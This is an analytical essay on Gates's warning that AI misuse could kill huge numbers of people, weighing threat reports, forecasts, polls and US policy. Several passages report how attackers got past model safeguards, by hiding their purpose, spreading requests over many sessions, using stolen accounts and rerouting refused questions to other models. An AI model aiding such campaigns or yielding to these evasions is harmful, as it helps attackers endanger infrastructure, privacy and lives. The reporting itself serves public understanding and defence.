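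The smallest operation is probably the most relevant to Gates's argument. In spring 2026 one French-speaking activist attacked 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. The activist combined the stolen material with data from earlier leaks, tens of millions of records in all, and published a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic says such a campaign would once have needed a team. The activist ran it for a month using Claude access stolen from paying customers, so checking the account holder's identity would have led investigators to the wrong person.

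The attackers in these operations relied on stolen passwords, exposed systems and outdated software, all of which defenders had seen before. AI made the attacks cheaper and faster, and let fewer people run more of them at once. None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The stricter safeguards on those models may have kept attackers out, or Anthropic may have missed others who got through.

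In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Most users still used Claude to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, and these were among the most dangerous.

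Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the rise from 33% to 56% could partly reflect better detection. They also chose accounts they had plenty of detail on, and Claude itself graded the users' technical skill. Still, the upward trend is consistent with what governments reported later in the year.

### Missiles, viruses and surveillance

Anthropic's September report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for weapons. Anthropic doesn't name the Houthis, the Iran-backed rebels who control the area, but news coverage often attributes the work to them. SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, links them to the work through their control of the territory, which makes their involvement likely but doesn't prove it.

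The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours went back to Claude to find out why.

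Anthropic found no evidence that the group had deployed a working weapon, and a failed rocket test is far smaller in scale than an attack that kills a billion people. But the group already had the hardware and some expertise. It lacked programmers, and AI could do their work. By the time Anthropic banned the group's accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

The same report contains five cases that come closer to Gates's main fear. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research was meant to make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of biologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. In another case, a researcher spent weeks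 using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the better models restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest ones, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help.

Anthropic does not accuse these scientists of intending harm, since similar research can lead to vaccines. They were trained people in established institutions, and nothing links them to terrorism. The chikungunya case is more useful as evidence about self-regulation, because one company's refusal did little more than redirect the customer. When Claude refused questions, the platform's developer sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator was back within days.

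Most other recorded misuse threatens people's privacy and politics more than their lives. One developer used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for a state intelligence service in Mali, aimed at a telephone network with about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the developer didn't stop the platform, because it ran on other AI models inside the country. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, though few real people seem to have noticed.

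### Attacks on power and water

A cyberattack is most likely to kill people if it interferes with something physical. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers often run pumps, valves and factory machines. In August 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and three other US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write tools for attacking a widely used family of Siemens controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), their joint advisory, lists energy, water, chemicals and food among the most targeted sectors and says that tampering could damage equipment or defeat safety systems.

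The agencies said AI had dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They believed that the attackers were exploring and preparing, and reported no physical damage. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial equipment, calls this the first half of an operation meant to cause physical effects, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. In his view, "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Unlike the five agencies, Proctor sells protection against such attacks.

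Two weeks before that warning, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states reported intrusions that officials suspected were Iranian. Greig mentions no use of AI in these cases, so it would be a mistake to count every intrusion into a water system in 2026 as evidence about AI.

In November Switzerland reported its first attacks by AI agents. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) initially said on its *Hot topics* (2026) page that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later its director said four of five attacks had succeeded. Three had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, two of them successfully, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). No major disruption followed. The NCSC had received 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the first half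 of the year, so known attacks by AI agents remain a small part of the total. But victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true share may be higher.

Britain's cybersecurity agency also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which temporarily took online services down. Like Anthropic, it found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster than before. Italy's cybersecurity agency described AI agents breaking into many systems within hours, according to The Hacker News.

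### How a cyberattack could kill many people

Breaking into a power company's computers doesn't by itself hurt anyone. To kill many people, attackers would have to reach the power equipment, get past its safety systems and any staff who can run it by hand, and keep it disabled for longer than backup supplies last. They would have to do this in many places at once, or neighbouring regions could send help.

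Past attacks have mostly failed at the later steps. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, the first confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Russia has since done far more damage to Ukraine's grid with missiles.

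Hospitals are more vulnerable because delays to treatment can be fatal. In 2024 criminals attacked a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals, and one hospital trust later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023) that attacks locking American hospitals out of their systems killed between 42 and 67 older patients from 2016 to 2021. These deaths are easy to miss because each patient was already ill, and only a statistical comparison reveals the excess.

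Accidents and natural disasters show what a more successful attack might do. A winter storm in Texas in 2021 left more than 4.5 million homes without power, some for days in freezing weather, and killed 246 people by the state's count. In 1993 a parasite got through a water treatment plant in Milwaukee, making about 400,000 people ill and killing dozens. An attack that did the same in 50 cities might kill thousands and be among the worst terrorist attacks in history. Even approaching a billion deaths, about four million times the toll in Texas, would require power, water and food supplies to fail across several continents and go unrepaired for months.

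Gates's figure is much harder to defend for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. An engineered virus could spread by itself from one victim to the next, whereas a blackout doesn't spread that way, and engineers start repairing the damage at once.

Neither Anthropic's reports nor the government warnings of 2026 attribute any death to an AI-assisted cyberattack. Some of the stolen drone designs may have helped Russia kill people in Ukraine, but nobody outside the Russian military could trace that. The closest case is the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in which the bomber killed himself and injured four others. US prosecutors said he had looked up information about explosives with an AI chatbot. Bombers found such information long before chatbots existed, so it isn't clear that AI made any difference.

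### More flaws than people can fix

Attackers often get into systems through *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that let someone do things the software's makers never intended. AI models have become very good at finding them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

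If that percentage holds steady while the total doubles, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws: 1.4% of 50,000 is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The figure for 2026 will probably also grow, since attackers may still exploit flaws recorded in October or November. On the other hand, most of the new discoveries came from people who wanted the flaws fixed, and each repair prevents an attacker who might have found the flaw independently from using it.

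AI is finding flaws much faster than people are repairing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other organisations' software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software, so only about 4% of the total had a confirmed fix. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software in their spare time, and when an AI model sends them hundreds of accurate reports, they still have to decide which are urgent and make sure the repairs don't break anything. Large companies can go faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

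When developers publish a fix, they also reveal where the flaw was, so attackers can target anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. Proctor told Greig that AI has shortened the time between the publication of a flaw and a working attack, even for people who couldn't have written the attack themselves.

Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let a stranger take control of a server without a password. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word had leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws first. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

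By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. Defenders seem to have won the first week, with advantages that included worldwide publicity, a fix that was quick to install and site owners willing to go offline. The Swiss NCSC also warned about devices with PHP built into them, whose owners may not know it is there. Less than a month later it issued a similar warning about Java, another widely used programming language.

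### Whether AI helps defenders more

There is a good case that AI will eventually make computers safer. Developers can check their code with a model before anyone else sees it, and a single fix can protect every user. If a program has a limited number of serious flaws, fixing most of them leaves attackers few to exploit. Companies can also give defenders their best models first, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos in April. In its report on the Chinese campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities attackers misused also make Claude crucial for defence, and said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence.

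Anthropic is less optimistic in its September report, saying that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. An attacker can try a thousand targets and ignore 990 failures, but a hospital can't risk installing a faulty update. The attacks of 2026 also relied heavily on stolen passwords and badly configured systems, which remain a problem even when the software has no flaws. A fix protects only those who install it, and the US agencies warn in their advisory that some owners of industrial controllers may not realise that outsiders can reach the devices, because a contractor set up the connection.

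Both arguments are probably right about different organisations. Microsoft and Google can use AI to find flaws and deliver repairs within days. A small town's water utility may have no security staff and run 20-year-old equipment. In October, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that infrastructure operators were running out of time. The average computer could become safer while the systems that lives depend on become easier to attack, at least for several years. Limits on AI models would give those operators some time, but somebody would still have to pay for new equipment and staff to maintain it.

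### What the record leaves out

Companies can report only what they detect. Anthropic says it sees only how people use Claude, so its reports leave out anyone who uses a downloaded model. Careful attackers are also harder to catch. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent people who used a well-monitored product and made mistakes.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which means that typical misuse is duller and less harmful. The company has reasons to make its investigators look effective, although admitting that spies and weapons developers used its product for months could put off customers. Outsiders can check parts of the story. Microsoft, for example, had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. But only Anthropic has the conversations, so nobody else can check how much of the work Claude did. Mandatory reporting to a public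 body with access to those records would make the evidence much better.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. Suppose there were a 10% chance each year that somebody would use AI to kill a very large number of people. The chance of getting through three years without such an attack would still be 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but the chance of at least one within ten years would be 65%. AI agents have been able to carry out most of a cyberattack for little more than a year. That is too short a time for a clean record to show whether the yearly risk is 10% or 0.1%, and most people would want very different laws in the two cases.

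If AI were already making cyberattacks much deadlier, one would expect several attacks that killed a few people before one that killed thousands. No such series has appeared, which is some reason to doubt that a mass-casualty cyberattack is close. The same reasoning is less reassuring for biological attacks, because a disease that spreads well could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody releases it.

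## What experts forecast and what the public wants

A few years without a catastrophe are not enough to estimate the odds of one, so researchers have asked biologists and experienced forecasters for their estimates. These are easier to judge after calculating what it would take to kill a billion people.

### A billion deaths in proportion

The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a billion deaths would be about 12% of humanity. A disease would kill that many if it infected 40% of people and killed 30% of those infected (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12), or if it infected 80% and killed 15%.

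Both parts of the first combination have happened, but in different diseases. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that the virus behind COVID-19 had infected about 44% of the world by November 2021, roughly two years after it appeared. The main form of smallpox killed about 30% of the unvaccinated people who caught it, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine.

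The 1918 influenza killed about 50 million of the world's 1.8 billion people, or nearly 3%, though estimates run from under 20 million to 100 million. For COVID-19, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of humanity. Gates's figure, about 12% of humanity, is roughly four times the 1918 share and sixty times the COVID-19 share. The Black Death of the fourteenth century probably killed more than 12%, but its victims had no antibiotics and didn't know what caused it.

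A very deadly disease has trouble spreading as widely as COVID-19 did. People with smallpox were mostly infectious once they were visibly ill, which helped health workers find and isolate them. The coronavirus spread partly because people passed it on before they felt sick, and because most cases were mild enough that many people went on with their lives. If a new disease were killing three in ten, far more people would stay at home without being told to. But some of the billion could die without catching it. If enough lorry drivers, nurses and power workers were sick or afraid to go out, people would die of hunger and of illnesses that hospitals normally treat.

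This arithmetic shows what Gates's figure requires, but not how likely such a disease is or whether AI could help anyone make one.

### Forecasts of an engineered epidemic

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities.

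The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but within months the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team.

The experts' estimate of 1.5% for a good score on a written test may not be their forecast now, because they gave it before the Active Site trial found that very few novices could finish the laboratory work, with or without AI. Someone who knew both results might choose a lower number. The estimates are also not very consistent with one another. The experts put the risk lower, at 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, even though making the virus is much closer to an attack than a good test score is. The gap is probably noise, so differences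 of a few tenths of a percentage point shouldn't carry much weight.

The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. In the influenza scenario, their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two measures were in place. First, developers would keep the most capable models' weights private and protect the models against *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Second, major economies would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These estimates support Gates's view that safeguards are worth having. The second measure is a legal duty that no AI company could impose on its own.

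A billion deaths is 10,000 times the survey's threshold of 100,000. How much less likely the larger disaster is depends on how quickly the odds fall as the death toll rises. Suppose, for illustration, that an epidemic ten times as deadly is half as likely. A billion is four such steps above 100,000, so a yearly risk of 1.5% would shrink to about 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100. If each step is a tenth as likely instead, the risk is 1 in 670,000. The survey results don't show which is closer. But even a 1 in 1,100 yearly chance of a billion deaths averages about 900,000 deaths a year, so a very unlikely event can still deserve a law.

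A GovAI report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses past cases and expert estimates to model attacks by people acting alone. In its scenario, AI helps people plan attacks and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. Dividing those deaths by the added risk gives about 1.4 million per epidemic, roughly 700 times fewer than the billion deaths Gates describes. The report values the added risk at about $100 billion a year. On that estimate, a legislator could justify expensive safeguards without accepting Gates's figure.

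In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts considered disasters of the size Gates describes. It defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. These forecasts suggest that informed people took the possibility seriously but thought it unlikely. Both groups thought biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The forecasts cover attacks and accidents with or without AI, and they predate ChatGPT.

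### Hubinger's 10%

Reuters placed Gates's warning in the same article as the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds the condition that the world lacks proper safeguards. Gates's warning and Hubinger's estimate both involve enormous numbers of deaths, but Hubinger was talking about loss of control of future systems, while Gates was talking about misuse of current ones. Gates gave no probability or deadline.

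If a new laboratory trial found that the best models of 2026 don't help anyone grow a virus, Gates's case would be much weaker, but Hubinger would have little reason to change his estimate.

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Hubinger considers the present risk low, so in his view most of the danger must come later in the decade. His figure is a degree of belief, because there are no past cases to count.

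Other informed people give much lower estimates than Hubinger's. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with little effect. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5%, with no deadline. Hubinger's estimate covers a much shorter period than any of these. He has seen more recent models than those respondents had, including some that the public can't use. But people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so his colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

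Nobody can properly score such a forecast, because if humanity survives to 2036, that would fit both a 10% risk and a risk of almost zero.

### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. The virology test is one example, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, is another. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

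Predictions about the consequences have often erred the other way, by overestimating AI's effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, although AI has become very good at reading some kinds of scan. Forecasters for the Active Site trial also greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the main tasks.

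Correcting Gates's claim for these errors would mean assuming both that models will be more capable than most people expect and that people will achieve less with them. The second correction may shrink as AI agents do more of the work themselves. They already do so in some cyberattacks, but for now a person still has to do the lab work of growing a virus.

### What the polls asked

Gates's remark that no one thinks self-regulation is enough is much easier to test, because pollsters asked Americans about it repeatedly in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to his wording. Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults whether they would support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes while 9% said no. The poll ran from 24 to 27 September, so almost everyone answered before the full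 interview aired.

Respondents also shared Gates's order of priorities, with 52% more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Support is lower when a poll offers "less regulation" as an alternative. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation, 12% wanted less, and about a fifth were content with the present amount or unsure. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its result is less lopsided than Quinnipiac's, so its politics probably don't explain the majority. People readily agree to "independent safety standards" because the phrase sounds sensible and they don't have to think about who would write the standards.

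The smallest share against regulation comes from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. Its *New Polling* reported that 6% of voters in states with competitive Senate races and 8% in toss-up House districts preferred no regulation. If the true figure is anywhere near that, more than ten million American adults hold the view attributed to "no one".

Majorities in both parties want more oversight. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 Americans in which 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. So did 73% of people who use AI every day. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.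 *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said development was too fast.

The gap between the parties may be new. In March, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). By October, support was much higher among Democrats than among Republicans, perhaps because Trump had spent the autumn opposing new laws. The pollsters asked different questions, though, so part of the change may come from the wording.

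The summer's incidents can't explain all of the support either. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, came out on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face. In the survey, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deployed them, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. 43% thought rules that the industry drafts for itself would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

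Opinion divides when a question mentions rival countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if it might mean falling behind. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but not China, and 69% of respondents in the same Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China (*AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, Claims Journal, 2026). A politician who opposes regulation could win over some of the 86% by talking about China.

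Many voters also care more about other issues. When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, while 21% chose AI, three times the share in December 2025. Some of those who want AI laws are also worried about different dangers from Gates, and a law about jobs might satisfy many of them without helping to prevent bioterrorism. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that 84% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% worried that it could get out of control and endanger humanity.

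People who want more regulation don't necessarily trust the government to do it. Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. The 21% who included AI companies are another reason not to take "no one" literally, although they could also have picked a regulator to oversee those companies.

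### People who disagree with Gates

Some prominent people have argued against outside regulation for years. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can. He argued that most misuse of AI would already be a crime, so governments should enforce existing laws and use AI to strengthen their defences. This is a reasonable approach to fraud, where the police can catch the criminal and a court can order repayment, but a poor one for an engineered disease, because punishing the attacker afterwards doesn't stop an epidemic.

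Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, objected to a different kind of rule. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and that worrying about extinction was premature when no AI could match a cat. He was more willing to accept rules for particular products. Andreessen and LeCun objected more because they doubted the danger was grave than because they trusted companies to contain it. They made these arguments before models could outscore virologists or carry out most of a cyberattack.

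Trump is the most powerful person to have endorsed self-regulation outright. On 29 September, two days after Gates's interview aired, he announced that AI executives had agreed at a White House lunch to voluntary safety measures in place of new federal rules. The executives may have agreed without considering those measures sufficient, and Amodei called for legislation two months later.

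## The Trump administration's approach and the argument about China

Trump has praised self-policing by AI companies, and his administration has tried to keep new legal duties off them. But it has also arranged to test their models before release, set conditions on the AI that federal agencies buy, and punished a company that refused its demands.

### The Action Plan and the states

On returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In July he issued an AI Action Plan of nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead abroad (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The White House's later fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence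 Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasises the plan's call to remove "onerous regulations".

Other parts of the plan are closer to what Gates wants. It recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help people develop biological weapons. It also recommended that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. But the plan only set priorities for agencies, and DNA screening was still voluntary in early 2026.

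In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The same fact sheet calls those laws an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against a multi-year block on state AI laws.

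The administration intervenes much more as a customer. Another order from July 2025 stops federal agencies from using models with what the administration considers ideological bias. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Other AI companies may now hesitate to refuse government requests, even when compliance is formally voluntary.

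### Testing models before release

The Commerce Department has had a small body for testing AI models since the Biden administration. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give it early access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). These agreements let federal experts check the models for dangerous abilities, but CAISI can't stop a model's release.

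Trump's order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), went further. It told officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it even to selected partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

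The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A company can therefore decline to take part, or release a model even after the government has found something alarming in it.

The classified tests also measure only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at virology but poor at hacking would not qualify for review under the order. The best models have been good at both, and reviewers will probably see the ones that are strong in virology, but the order doesn't require anyone to test them for help with pathogens.

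On 4 August the leading companies went to the White House and accepted a framework based on the order. The administration did not publish the framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) described its contents, citing people familiar with the discussions. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and a mix of officials will review them rather than a single agency.

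Like Hassabis's plan, the framework would miss failures during a company's internal tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It may partly address this problem, since it reportedly limits the company's own access to a model during the review.

People who rarely agree objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for stricter rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Both have a point, because the government can't enforce the framework against a company that ignores it, and a company that wants to stay in the government's favour can't easily contest how officials apply it.

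### What Trump called a hoax

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump published six social media posts about AI. In one he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster, and I'm right now breaking another Hoax" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He described the hoax as the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world and that robots would march into cities. He called it wilder than the "Russia hoax", his name for the investigations into his first campaign's links with Russia, and the "Global Warming Scam". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

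Trump was dismissing loss of control, the danger that Coxon and Hubinger had warned about the week before. When Gates replied on NBC that the danger was "not a hoax at all", he was talking mostly about misuse, so the two men were partly arguing about different things. Trump's administration accepts some of what Gates says about misuse by hackers, since Trump acknowledged in his June order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but it does not accept that the problem requires a law.

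A week after the posts, Gates told CBS News that Trump was asking the question everybody starts with: "Isn't this just like the technologies of the past?" Trump's allies are harsher about the people raising the alarm. David Sacks, his AI adviser, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). Some groups that warn about AI do have rich donors, but their funding doesn't affect whether a model can help somebody break into a hospital's computers.

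### The case against new rules

The administration's official AI website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race in which whoever builds the largest system of AI products will "set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". Even a person who shares Gates's fears has some reason to take this argument seriously. When people use American models on American servers, the companies can watch for attackers and ban them, but no one can do this with models downloaded from China. Rules that made American products slow or expensive could therefore make misuse harder to detect by pushing users to Chinese models.

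Releasing models quickly can also help defenders. Trump's June order directs officials to help get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are among the organisations least able to protect themselves. A long review before each release would delay their access to new models.

Opponents of new rules also argue, as Andreessen did in 2023, that existing law covers most of the harm. Identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud are already federal crimes, and the June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to commit them. Developing a biological weapon can bring a life sentence. But the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and these laws place few duties on companies whose models are used to commit these crimes.

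The third argument is that early rules protect large firms. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but a quarter of revenue for one that takes in $20 million. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, suggests the worry is realistic. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps on Google's store out of the market and halved the number of new ones.

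The GDPR applied to almost every business that handled personal data, however small, but a rule limited to frontier models would affect perhaps a dozen companies, most of them very rich. The administration's private framework may do more to favour large firms, because small ones can't prepare for a review whose criteria they haven't seen. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump about the framework. They warned in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

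### How much safeguards would slow American companies

Gates told NBC that safeguards would not hold the United States back. There is little evidence on what safeguards cost, and much of it concerns other kinds of AI. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these additions equal 5 to 9% of the original cost, a noticeable expense for a small software firm.

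Paperwork and tests add relatively little to the cost of a frontier model because training is so expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If a company spent $50 million on extra tests and auditors (an invented and fairly generous figure), that would be 5% of the cost of a $1 billion run. The leading companies also do much of this work already, so a law would mostly stop them from doing less.

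Lost time is a more serious drawback, and the amount depends on whether the law delays releases or development. Suppose American companies are 90 days ahead of Chinese ones. A compulsory 30-day review would cut the lead in released products to 60 days. The lead would still be 60 days after ten releases, because companies can train the next model while officials examine the last one. But if a rule slowed development itself by 10%, American companies would lose about 36 days every year and, if their Chinese rivals kept up their pace, the whole lead in two and a half years.

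Companies now use their newest models to write code and do research, so a review that locked staff out of those models, as the August framework reportedly does, would slow development as well as release.

Some safeguards would lengthen the US lead over China. A law requiring companies to secure their model weights would make the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Monitoring customers also makes models harder to copy. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Checking who is using a model, and for what, could catch terrorists as well as companies trying to copy it.

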